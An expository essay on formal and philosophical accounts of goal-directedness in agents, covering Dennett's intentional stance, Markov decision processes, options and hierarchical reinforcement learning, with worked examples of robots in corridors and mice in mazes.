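# Formal accounts of goals and goal-directedness in computational agents

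## What a goal is, and what has to be explained

A goal is what an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about or maintain. A traveller's goal may be to reach Lisbon, and a thermostat's goal, if it has one, is to keep a room at twenty degrees. Goal-directedness is the property of behaving for the sake of a goal, and it often comes in degrees. Agency is the wider capacity to act, and most accounts treat goal-directedness as one part of it. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, for example, counts goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, planning, acting for reasons and efficacy (the power to affect the world without a helper).

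Writers disagree about whether a goal has to be inside the agent. In *GOALIATH*, a theory of human action control, Hommel (2021) quotes an earlier survey of psychology that defines goals as "internal representations of desired states". By this definition, a creature without such a representation has no goal, however purposeful it looks. The looser definition above leaves the question open.

Goals also differ from desires and habits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a desire may never affect what anyone does, and that a habit may continue when it no longer makes sense. They describe a goal as steering behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it, and as combining with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If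 she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

### A mouse that keeps reaching the cheese

Imagine a mouse at the entrance of a small maze, where a corridor leads to a junction with a left arm and a right arm. Before each run, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which arm will have a piece of cheese at its end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and it turns the correct way run after run. When the experimenter blocks the direct route, the mouse takes a longer one. Once it has eaten the cheese, it stops searching.

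Most people would say that the mouse is after the cheese. Its behaviour shows the signs of goal-directed movement that Ferrero describes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*: only some of the things the mouse could do would bring it closer to the cheese, it tends to do those things, it adjusts when something gets in the way, and it stops when it arrives. But Ferrero points out that some physical systems also drift towards an equilibrium and return to it after a push, as a marble does in a bowl, and we may not want to say that the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

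Two things about the mouse need explaining, and they are easily confused. The first is how to represent its goal. We could write the goal as a condition that is either true or false ("the mouse has the cheese"), as a score for each way a run can end, or as a list of places to reach in order. The representation might be in the mouse's brain, in a robot mouse's memory, or only in the experimenter's notebook. The second is what makes the behaviour goal-directed, that is, what makes it true that the mouse runs for the sake of the cheese.

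Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the other. A shopping list represents a goal but cannot act on it. A very simple robot could reach the cheese in a maze every time by turning towards the stronger smell at each junction, with nothing inside it that represents cheese. Hommel makes this point about a rat in a labyrinth. Observers find it efficient to describe the rat's path as an attempt to reach a certain place, but that concept is theirs, and only evidence can settle whether anything in the rat's head corresponds to it.

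### States, policies, rewards and utilities

Much of the formal work on goals borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the *agent* as the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* as everything outside it. In the maze, the mouse is the agent, and the walls, doors and cheese are part of the environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a new situation.

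The *state* is the situation at one step. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* treats the state as whatever information the agent has about its environment at that step, which ideally summarizes everything in the past that still matters. One state of the maze is "the mouse is at the junction and the cheese is on the left".

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, whose own mouse faces a single choice between left and right, consider a policy that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. In symbols, with π for the policy,

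π(left | cheese on the left) = 0.8 and π(right | cheese on the left) = 0.2,

and the same the other way round when the cheese is on the right. A policy describes what the mouse does and is silent about why. If a warm lamp always hung above the cheese, a mouse that wanted warmth could have exactly this policy too.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of a whole task. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards that follow. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Suppose a door in the maze slams shut the first time the mouse passes it. If the state records only the mouse's position, it doesn't determine what a step backwards will do, because that also depends on whether the mouse has been through the door before. The modeller can fix this by adding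 "door open" or "door shut" to the state.

The rewards in an MDP come from a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each experience. The agent's goal is then to maximise the accumulated total. Usually later rewards count for less, so that the total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Let the mouse get a reward of 1 on reaching the cheese and 0 at every other step, and let γ be 0.9. If it reaches the cheese on the third step, the total is 0.9² = 0.81. If it takes a detour and arrives on the fifth, the total is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The reward function never mentions speed, but with this discount the shorter route is the better one. When chance plays a part, the agent maximises the average total that it can expect.

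A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. A mouse that goes the correct way with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, while a mouse that chooses at random has an expected utility of 0. Abel and Ho explain that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. For example, if we scored the two outcomes 10 and 0, the expected utilities would be 8 and 5, and the two mice would rank the same.

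Reward and utility, as the words are used here, are two ways of writing down a goal. Rewards are given at each step and added up, while a utility is assigned to an outcome as a whole. Neither definition requires the mouse to represent these numbers in its head.

### The intentional stance

We can predict what the mouse will do without opening it up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of belief and desire on this ability. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore its physical makeup and assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance fails if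 the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, and we then have to use the physical stance.

Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. The mouse in the maze has smelled cheese on the left, so it believes the cheese is there. It is hungry, so it wants the cheese. We therefore predict that it will turn left. If we block the left arm but leave another route to the cheese, we can use the same beliefs and desires to predict a detour without knowing anything about the mouse's muscles.

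Dennett writes that the intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and also on most other mammals, on birds, fish and insects, and on chess computers. It even works a little on thermostats. One objection is that it then works on everything, including a lectern, which could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this description gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

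A second objection is that goals would then exist only for observers who can't do the physics fast enough. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, and who never think of him as wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would still miss what this order has in common with countless other movements, by other people, that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This pattern is visible only when we describe the movements in terms of beliefs and desires, but it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

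### Does the goal have to be inside?

*Instrumentalism* about goals, which usually starts from Dennett's view, holds that a system has a goal in so far as attributing the goal to it helps to explain or predict its behaviour. *Realism* about goals also requires the system to have particular internal states or processes that play the right causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, most defenders of the standard philosophical theory of action, which explains an intentional action by the mental states that cause it, assume some form of realism.

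Two robot mice might both reach the cheese on every run. One stores a map, marks the position of the cheese on it and computes a route. The other has two smell sensors wired to its wheels so that it always turns towards the stronger smell. If "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts both robots equally well, an instrumentalist has the same reason to attribute that goal to each. A realist will want to look at the wiring, and may well decide that only the robot with the map has a goal, even if the realist and the instrumentalist agree about every movement the robots make.

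Some of the vocabulary follows this division. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea calls a system "outcome-directed" when the claim is only about its behaviour, and keeps "goal-directed" for accounts that rely on real internal representations. Dung uses "goal-directed" for both but distinguishes levels. A system is *minimally* goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps to predict, understand or control it. A bacterium that avoids noxious chemicals meets this condition, but a pocket calculator does not. *High-level* goal-directedness requires the system to represent how valuable the possible outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to use both to choose its action.

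The positions are closer than their labels suggest. Dennett claims a mild form of realism, since it is an objective fact whether the intentional stance succeeds with a given system. He also thinks that this success is evidence about the system's internal organisation. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well as a room's temperature, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If it could also detect shivering occupants, had some knowledge of geography and bought its own fuel, it would be hard to find anything else the device could do, and its internal organisation would have to be more complicated to match. Dennett denies that there must always be a hidden fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has. When people deceive themselves, for example, he thinks there may be no such fact, whereas a stronger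 realist would insist that there is.

### Three kinds of unity

So far the mouse has pursued one goal in one short run. Most goals take longer and belong to agents that also have other goals, so we have to explain what keeps an agent pursuing a goal over time.

In a single run, the mouse leaves the entrance, turns left at the junction, squeezes under a barrier and reaches the cheese. We count these steps as parts of one pursuit, but we would not count a pause to scratch an ear. *Agency and time* (Ferrero, 2022) contrasts building a house with amassing a pile of stones. Each new stone simply follows the last, whereas the acts of a house-builder have their places in an overall structure. Planning programs often represent such a structure as a tree of subgoals, which are intermediate results that the agent pursues because they help to reach a further goal. A definition of agency needs some account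 of this kind of unity, because otherwise we cannot tell an agent that pursues a single complicated goal from one that does several unrelated things in a row.

A goal also has to stay the same over time. Persistence was among the marks of goal-directed behaviour in the mouse, and we can say that an agent persisted only if we can say that it was still pursuing the same goal. Suppose that a noise sends the mouse into hiding halfway through the maze, and that ten minutes later it comes out and heads for the cheese. Has it resumed its old goal, or acquired a new one just like it? The difficulty is greater for people. Ferrero observes that nobody can act at a distance in time, so we can carry out a long project only through a series of momentary actions, and what we care about may change along the way. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose view Ferrero summarises, holds that plans keep such a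 project together, because an intention for the future settles what to do later and normally stays in place unless there is reason to reconsider.

We can call these two kinds together the *unity of a goal*. *Unity of purpose* is a relation among different goals of the same agent. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. Either goal alone would be simple to pursue, but with both, he has to weigh them against each other in a fairly stable way. If he gorges himself one moment and makes a show of restraint the next, each act undermines the goal of the other. The mouse would have the same problem if there were a cat near the cheese. If the mouse turned round every few steps, first towards the food and then away from the cat, it would end up both hungry and exposed.

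An agent can have one kind of unity and lack another. The dithering mouse may plan each approach and each retreat flawlessly and still achieve very little, because its goals keep getting in each other's way. Shea therefore thinks it is not enough to define an agent by how well it works out the best means to a goal at a given moment.

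## How a hierarchy of subgoals represents a goal

Programs have been planning how to achieve goals since the 1950s, and many use a tree of subgoals. The goal is at the top, and the actions the agent can perform directly are at the bottom.

For example, a robot might start on square 2 of a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with the goal of reaching the exit on square 6. A locked door stands between squares 4 and 5, and the key is on square 0. In one time step, the robot can move to an adjacent square, pick up the key, or unlock the door from square 4. The quickest solution takes ten steps. The robot first moves away from the exit to fetch the key, which takes three steps, then takes five to reach and unlock the door and two to reach the exit.

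### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve many kinds of problem with one method, *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them and looks for an action that would reduce it. If the agent can't perform the action yet, achieving whatever is missing becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to the subgoal.

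In the corridor, the difference is that the robot is on square 2, not square 6. Walking would remove the difference, but only if the door were open, so an open door becomes a subgoal. Unlocking would open the door, but the robot has no key, so having the key becomes a further subgoal. The robot has to be on square 0 to pick up the key, and nothing stops it from walking there. The program has now found something the robot can do, and it can work back up the tree to the exit. A cruder program that always moved the robot closer to the exit would get stuck at the door.

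Each subgoal in this tree has a reason. The robot needs the key only to open the door, so if a passer-by opens it, the program can infer that the robot no longer needs the key.

Means-ends analysis also became a theory of human thinking. The psychologist John Anderson (1993) argued that problem solving organises human thought and mainly takes the form of means-ends analysis. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had already proposed that behaviour consists of loops with four stages: test, operate, test, exit. Their best-known example is hammering a nail. We test whether the head is flush with the wood, hit it if it sticks up, test again, and stop once it is flush. Hitting the nail consists of two smaller loops, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down, so the loops nest as subgoals do, and each has its own test for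 success.

### Hierarchical task networks

The General Problem Solver starts from a situation to bring about, whereas a *hierarchical task network* starts from a task to carry out, such as "leave the corridor". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that higher-level tasks break down into subtasks until only primitive tasks are left, which the agent can execute directly.

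The planner usually gets its decompositions from a library of recipes, called methods, that people have written. If the door is locked, the method for leaving the corridor is to fetch the key, open the door, and walk to the exit. If the door is open, a different method applies, which is just to walk to the exit. The planner picks a method that suits the situation, replaces the task with its subtasks, and does the same for each subtask. "Fetch the key" becomes "walk to square 0" and "pick up the key", and the walk becomes two single moves. If the planner can't complete a plan with one method, it goes back and tries another.

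The planner considers only combinations of actions that its methods contain, so it searches much less but can miss a solution. If the robot could escape through a window but no method included climbing out of one, the planner would not find that way out, whereas means-ends analysis might.

The links in the tree also have a different meaning. "Fetch the key" is there because a recipe lists it, and the recipe need not record what the key is for. If the passer-by opens the door just after the planner has finished, the robot will still walk to square 0 and fetch a key it doesn't need, unless it plans again. This is one way the subgoals in a decomposition can stop serving the overall goal.

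### Options

Both of these methods assume that the program knows in advance what its actions will do. In reinforcement learning, the agent may not know this, and the same action may have different results on different occasions. To handle longer courses of action in this setting, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the *option*, which has three parts:

(I, π, β).

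I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. For "fetch the key", I contains the states in which the robot doesn't have the key. Under π, the robot moves left to square 0 and then picks up the key. β is 1 once the robot has the key and 0 before that. After each action, the robot either stops the option, with the probability β gives for the new state, or takes another action from π.

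β does much the same job as the test in the hammering loop, but an option can also end in failure. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot that docks with its battery charger. Its designers might write the policy only for states in which the charger is in sight, and make the option stop either when the robot has docked or when it loses sight of the charger.

A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options by the same rule. Options can also select other options, forming a tree. While an option is running, the state alone may not determine what the agent does next. Suppose the robot also has the option "go to the window", and the window is on square 3. If we see the robot on square 2 without the key, it may be heading left to the key or right to the window. To predict its next move, we have to know which option it is following.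 The current option thus serves as the agent's internal record of its present subgoal.

The agent also needs a way of choosing between options. Sutton and colleagues define the value of an option as the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts the option now and then continues with a given policy. If it always continues with the best option available, the value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)].

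Here the agent starts option o in state s, and the option ends k steps later in state s′. The rewards r and the discount factor γ work as they did for the mouse, max selects the best next option o′, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

Let the robot get a reward of 1 on reaching the exit and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. It is easiest to work backwards from the exit:

- With the door open and the robot on square 4, "reach the exit" takes two steps and earns the reward on the second, so its value is 0.9.
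- With the key in hand on square 0, "open the door" takes five steps and earns nothing itself. Its value is 0.9⁵ × 0.9, or about 0.531.
- At the start, "fetch the key" takes three steps. Its value is 0.9³ × 0.531, or about 0.387.
- "Go to the window" takes one step, but the key is then four steps away instead of three. Its value is 0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 0.531, or about 0.314.

The robot therefore fetches the key. The value of 0.387 is 0.9⁹, the discounted total for any run that reaches the exit on the tenth step. Grouping the steps into options changes how the robot decides, but not the value of reaching the exit. The overall goal is specified in the reward function, which includes neither the key nor the door, rather than in the options.

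The robot can also use values to decide when to abandon a subgoal. Suppose the passer-by opens the door when the robot has reached square 1. Going straight to the exit now takes five steps and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. If the robot fetches the key first, the trip takes eight steps and is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting options in such cases.

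### Rewards for reaching a subgoal

So far we have assumed that the robot can already carry out each option. If it has to learn how, the reward at the exit helps very little. A robot that moves at random will rarely fetch the key, open the door and reach the exit in one run, and until it does, every step earns 0.

The usual remedy is a *pseudo-reward*, an extra reward that the agent gets for reaching an option's subgoal and uses only to learn that option's policy. *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) explains how this works. Suppose that picking up the key earns a pseudo-reward of 1. Within "fetch the key", squares 0, 1 and 2 then have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The values rise towards the key, so the robot can learn which way to go without having seen the exit.

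At the level above, the pseudo-reward doesn't count. Otherwise the robot might do better by dropping the key and picking it up again than by leaving. When an option ends, the agent instead compares how things turned out with what it had expected when the option began:

δ = (reward during the option) + γᵏV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the agent's current estimate of the value of a state. If the robot had valued its starting position at 0.30 and now values having the key at 0.531, then δ = 0 + 0.9³ × 0.531 − 0.30, or about 0.087. Things went better than expected. The agent raises its estimate for the starting position by a fraction of δ and becomes more likely to choose "fetch the key" there again.

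### Why psychologists adopted the scheme

Reinforcement learning had already given psychologists models of conditioning and of the brain chemical dopamine. But these models dealt with very simple tasks, and Botvinick and colleagues point out that learning time grows faster and faster as the number of states and actions increases. An animal that learned this way would have the same problem. Options offered a solution, and they fitted psychologists' long-held belief that people build large tasks out of smaller ones. For instance, "add sugar" can be part of making coffee or tea.

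Options reduce the number of decisions an agent has to make to reach a goal. If the route takes seven actions, an agent without options has to make seven correct choices, whereas an agent with two suitable options has to make only two. Botvinick and colleagues tested this in a simulation of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move one square at a time in any of eight directions, and in each room it also had two options, one for going to each door. They first trained the options for 50,000 steps using only pseudo-rewards. When they then put a reward in one of the rooms, the agent learned to reach it faster than an agent that had only single moves.

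The advantage depended on that earlier training and on the choice of subgoals. Without the training, the options slowed the agent down at first, although it later settled on the best route sooner. When the options led to windows instead of doors, the agent learned more slowly than with no options. In a third version, the experimenters opened a shortcut between two rooms. By the end of training, agents with only single moves usually took the shortcut and needed 9.73 steps on average, while agents with the doorway options never used it and needed 11.79.

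Botvinick and colleagues see a parallel with people, who solve a new problem faster if it resembles earlier ones but can also get stuck in old methods. In a 1942 experiment, Luchins found that people did worse on problems if they had first practised on others that called for a different strategy. The parallel makes it plausible that people learn something like options, but it doesn't show that the brain stores them. By 2009, there was good evidence that neurons in the prefrontal cortex represent the task an animal is doing, but only indirect evidence that they also represent its separate subtasks.

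Human behaviour doesn't always divide into self-contained subtasks either. The way we pick up a pencil depends on whether we will write with it or use the eraser, so we can't use the same "pick up the pencil" subtask unchanged in both cases. Spreading jam on bread and spreading icing on a cake have a lot in common, but options in their standard form can't easily make use of this partial overlap.

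A designer or an algorithm also has to choose the subgoals. One method selects states that often occur on the way to a reward, and another selects bottlenecks in a map of the whole task. Both would pick out the doorways in the four rooms. A third method makes surprising events into subgoals, so the agent tries to bring them about again, much as an infant who has turned on a light by accident may keep flicking the switch.

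### From video games to language models

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and cross a room to get a key, which earns 100 points, and then open a door, which earns 300. DQN, a program that had learned many other Atari games from the images on the screen, scored 0 because it almost never came across a reward. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes h-DQN, a program with two parts. A *meta-controller* chooses a subgoal, such as reaching the key or a ladder, and learns from the game's points. A *controller* chooses the joystick moves and gets a reward for reaching the subgoal. After training, h-DQN scored about 400 points per game.

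However, Kulkarni and colleagues supplied h-DQN's possible subgoals by building a custom detector that picked out objects on the screen. They also trained the controller for about 2.3 million steps before training the two parts together.

The meta-controller was also limited because it chose each subgoal from the current state alone. *Deep Goal Reasoning* (Yuan and Munoz-Avila, 2021) analyses which tasks such a system can solve. In a corridor task, for example, the agent might start in the middle and get the full reward only if it visits the right-hand end twice before leaving at the left. If the state records only the agent's position, a fully trained system will choose the same subgoal every time it is at the right-hand end, so it will either leave after one visit or keep coming back for ever. Yuan and Munoz-Avila prove that a system that also remembers where it has been can solve the task.

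More recent designs often leave the choice of subgoals to a large language model, a program trained on text that can write plans in ordinary sentences. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that Webb and colleagues published in 2025. Each of its six modules is a language model with its own job. One breaks the task into subgoals, another proposes actions, and the others check for errors, predict what an action will lead to, evaluate the result and coordinate the work. For the corridor, the first module might write "get the key, open the door, go to the exit" without being given a method or a list of objects.

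Liu and colleagues report strong results for this planner on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on PlanBench, a set of planning problems. But the planner also searches through possible actions, so these scores don't measure the effect of decomposition alone. Other systems have no separate module for subgoals. For example, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and any decomposition has to happen within that single model.

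### Decomposition as a yardstick

An agent's ability to break down a goal can also be a measure of how advanced it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this ability in their scale of goal complexity, one of four dimensions on which they compare AI agents. They apply the scale to four systems, all now several years old.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal, so it isn't an agent | |
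| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go |
| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; Waymo's self-driving car |
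| GC.5 | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague instructions | |

Waymo's car gets a high grade because it has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules while balancing safety against speed and comfort. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring complexity by the number of steps a task requires, or by comparing it with the work a person would need to do.

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean an easy goal. AlphaGo is only at GC.2 because it only tries to win at Go, but winning at Go is far harder than getting out of a corridor with the help of three subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, yet they also note that it lacks the kind of reasoning that breaks such requests into subtasks. An agent may handle a goal that people would divide into parts without dividing it that way itself,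 and we would have to look at more than its answers to find out whether it divides the goal.

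## Whether the parts add up to one goal

A tree of subgoals might also explain why several steps count as parts of one pursuit, since they all serve subgoals in the same tree. This explanation works only when achieving the subgoals brings the agent closer to the goal at the top, which doesn't always happen.

### Two ways to be optimal

A robot in a room with two doors has to reach the exit of the building. Door A is 2 steps away, and the exit is 8 steps beyond it. Door B is 3 steps away, and the exit is 3 steps beyond it. The robot's tree divides the goal into two subtasks, which are to leave the room as quickly as possible and then walk to the exit. The robot therefore leaves by door A and takes the shortest route from there. It carries out both subtasks perfectly but takes 10 steps, whereas going through door B would have taken 6.

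Dietterich (2000) uses a very similar robot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* to distinguish two standards. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if the agent performs each subtask in the way that earns the most reward within that subtask, including any pseudo-reward for the state in which the subtask ends, given how it performs the smaller subtasks below it. The robot that leaves by door A meets the recursive standard but not the hierarchical one. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible one, because the hierarchy can rule out the best course of action, just as the corridor robot had no method for climbing out of the window.

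To see what the robot overlooks, we can use a formula from Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, which splits the value of a choice into three parts:

Q = Qr + Qc + Qe.

Qr is the reward the agent expects while it carries out the choice itself. Qc is the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and Qe is everything after that. Let each step earn a reward of −1, with no discount. The robot's first step then has these values:

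| First step | Qr | Qc | Qe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards door A | −1 | −1 | −8 | −10 |
| Towards door B | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

The subtask "leave the room" includes only Qr and Qc, which add up to −2 for door A and −3 for door B. By that measure, the robot is right to choose door A. Door B's advantage comes entirely from Qe, which the subtask leaves out.

The robot goes wrong from only some starting points. Once the robot has left the room, the route through door A is 5 steps longer, so door A is the better choice only if it is nearer by more than 5 steps. The robot makes a mistake when door A is nearer by 1 to 4 steps. If the doors are equally near, they are equally good for the subtask, even though the whole route through door A is 5 steps longer. Dietterich's program breaks such ties in a fixed order so that it always learns the same policy, but the order is arbitrary and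 could lead the robot to the wrong door.

Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it lets a program solve each subtask without reference to the larger task. A robot that has learned to leave a room by the nearest door can use that skill wherever it has to go next. If its choice of door depended on its destination, it would have to relearn the skill whenever the destination changed.

In a worse case, an agent succeeds at every subtask but never reaches the overall goal. Suppose, in a variation on Dietterich's example, that the designer lets the second subtask end when the robot either reaches the exit or leaves the second room, which seems natural because the first subtask is defined similarly. When the robot has just come through door B, it is 3 steps from the exit and only 1 step from the room it came from, so the quickest way to finish the second subtask is to go back. The first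 subtask then starts again, and the robot goes back and forth forever. To prevent this, the designer has to count only reaching the exit as success in the second subtask.

The robot that goes through door A wastes 4 steps, but it is still pursuing the single goal of reaching the exit, since a single pursuit doesn't have to be efficient. The robot that keeps going back and forth is a harder case. Each of its steps serves a subtask in a tree that has "reach the exit" at the top, yet we would hardly call its behaviour organised to reach the exit.

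### Combining goals and combining behaviour

Similar trouble arises when an agent puts two goals together. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that may have to collect a big cheese and a small blue one (goal A), or the same big cheese and a small pink one (goal B). Each goal has its own best route. If we combine the two routes by averaging them, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first, and then find the best route for the combined goal, the rat collects all three cheeses. In symbols,

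π*(A) ⊕ π*(B) ≠ π*(A ⊕ B),

where π* is the best policy for a goal and ⊕ means "combined with".

For example, the big cheese might be 4 squares north of the rat, with the blue cheese 2 squares north and 1 west, and the pink cheese 2 squares north and 1 east. Halfway along, the route through the blue cheese is one square to the west and the route through the pink cheese is one square to the east, so their average passes between the two. A planner that works through a tree wouldn't usually average its subtasks, but doing them in turn can take extra steps. If the rat follows the best route for goal A and then goes back for the pink cheese, it takes 9 steps. It could collect all three in 8 by visiting both small cheeses on the way to the big one.

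People seem to find some of these savings. A person with a letter to post and bread to buy may choose a street that has both a postbox and a bakery, even if it isn't the shortest way to either. Correa, Callaway and colleagues (2019) propose in *Compositional subgoal representations* that people do this by representing and pursuing several subgoals at once. They built a formal model of such planning and compared it with the standard subgoal model, in which the planner pursues one subgoal at a time, and with models in which the planner has no subgoals and only searches a limited number of steps ahead.

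The model with several subgoals at once explained people's behaviour better than either kind of rival. Correa and colleagues also found that the number of subgoals people can pursue together is limited, and that the limit varies from person to person. They rank the models in a one-page abstract without giving the size of the differences, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. If they are right, people divide their goals more loosely than in a tree whose subtasks an agent completes one by one, because what a person does about one subgoal depends on which others they have in mind.

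### Passing values down the tree

Defenders of hierarchies can reply that the robot chose the wrong door only because its subtask lacked information, which we can supply. Dietterich points out that a suitable pseudo-reward at each door is enough. If the pseudo-reward is −8 at door A and −3 at door B, the subtask's totals become −10 and −6, and the robot chooses door B. A recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal.

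Dietterich credits Dean and Lin with a method for finding the pseudo-rewards. Their 1995 program starts with guesses, works out the best policy for each subtask, uses the result to correct its guesses, and repeats. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the program has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which may take longer than solving it once without subtasks. In practice, Dietterich relies on the programmer to choose the pseudo-rewards.

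Marthi and colleagues found a way for the program to calculate the values as it goes along. When it starts a subtask, it takes the values that the larger task gives to the possible end states and passes them down. For each choice u in state s, it then computes

Qe(s, u) = Σ P(e | s, u) V(e),

where e is a state in which the subtask may end, P is the probability of ending there, and V is the value of continuing from there. Suppose that heading for door B gets the robot out by that door with probability 0.8 and by door A with probability 0.2. Qe is then 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−8) = −4. The subtask may itself contain smaller subtasks, and the program repeats the calculation at each level.

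They tested this on a simulated taxi that served passengers on a 6-by-6 grid. Each step carried a penalty, and passengers paid different fares on arrival. A program that left out Qe learned a slightly worse policy than the programs that included it. It too often accepted high-paying passengers who were going to remote places, because it didn't account for where the taxi would be afterwards.

Their analysis also shows when a subtask can ignore the rest of the task. Once the taxi is heading to a particular passenger, every route ends in the same place, so Qe is the same for all of them and can't affect which is best. This no longer holds if the taxi has limited fuel, because a longer route leaves less for later. The program has to consider only the features of the end state that the subtask affects and that matter to the larger task. A taxi driver who owns shares may care about the stock market,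 but she can ignore it when choosing a route because her choice doesn't affect it.

This defence works for many ordinary trees. In the corridor, "fetch the key" could end only with the robot on square 0 holding the key, so the best way to fetch it was also the best way for the whole task. The subtask "leave the room" is different because it can end in two places.

Other repairs use the same information in different forms. A programmer can add the final destination to what the robot considers within the subtask, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) recommends when it matters which way the agent leaves. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes treat the subtasks as separate agents and let the larger task subsidize a better ending. In our example, door B is worth 5 more than door A to the larger task, so any subsidy over 1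 would make up for the extra step. We could also replace "leave the room" with two options, one for each door, and let the robot choose by their value for the whole task.

Rewards for intermediate goals can cause endless loops like that of the robot between the rooms, unless losing progress takes away the reward gained by making it. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for improving on the previous day's time. She could collect the most reward by alternating slow days with faster ones. To avoid this, she also has to count getting slower as a loss. If she gains a point for each minute saved and loses one for each minute added, then getting 10 minutes faster, 10 minutes slower and 10 minutes faster again earns 10 points, the same as a single 10-minute improvement. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999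 that extra rewards must equal the difference between a score for the new state and a score for the old one, or they may change which behaviour is best.

These repairs unify the subtasks through the reward for the whole task rather than through the tree, which still shows only that leaving the room is part of reaching the exit. The robot changes its choice because it now takes account of the value of reaching the exit from each door, and that value comes from the whole-task reward. The subtask also changes from "leave by the nearest door" to "leave by whichever door makes the whole trip shorter", which no longer makes sense without mentioning the exit. The more a subtask depends on the larger goal in this way, the more it loses the independence that was a large part of its appeal.

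Dietterich likewise reports that a program that has learned its values through a hierarchy can then pursue its goal better by no longer following the hierarchy strictly. At each step, it compares single actions by their value for the whole task. If the two doors are in opposite directions, a step towards door B puts the robot 2 steps from door B and 3 from door A. From there, even the old policy would leave by door B. The value of that first step is therefore −1 − 2 − 3 = −6, where the last term counts the steps beyond door B. A step towards door A has a value of −10, so the robot goes towards door B.

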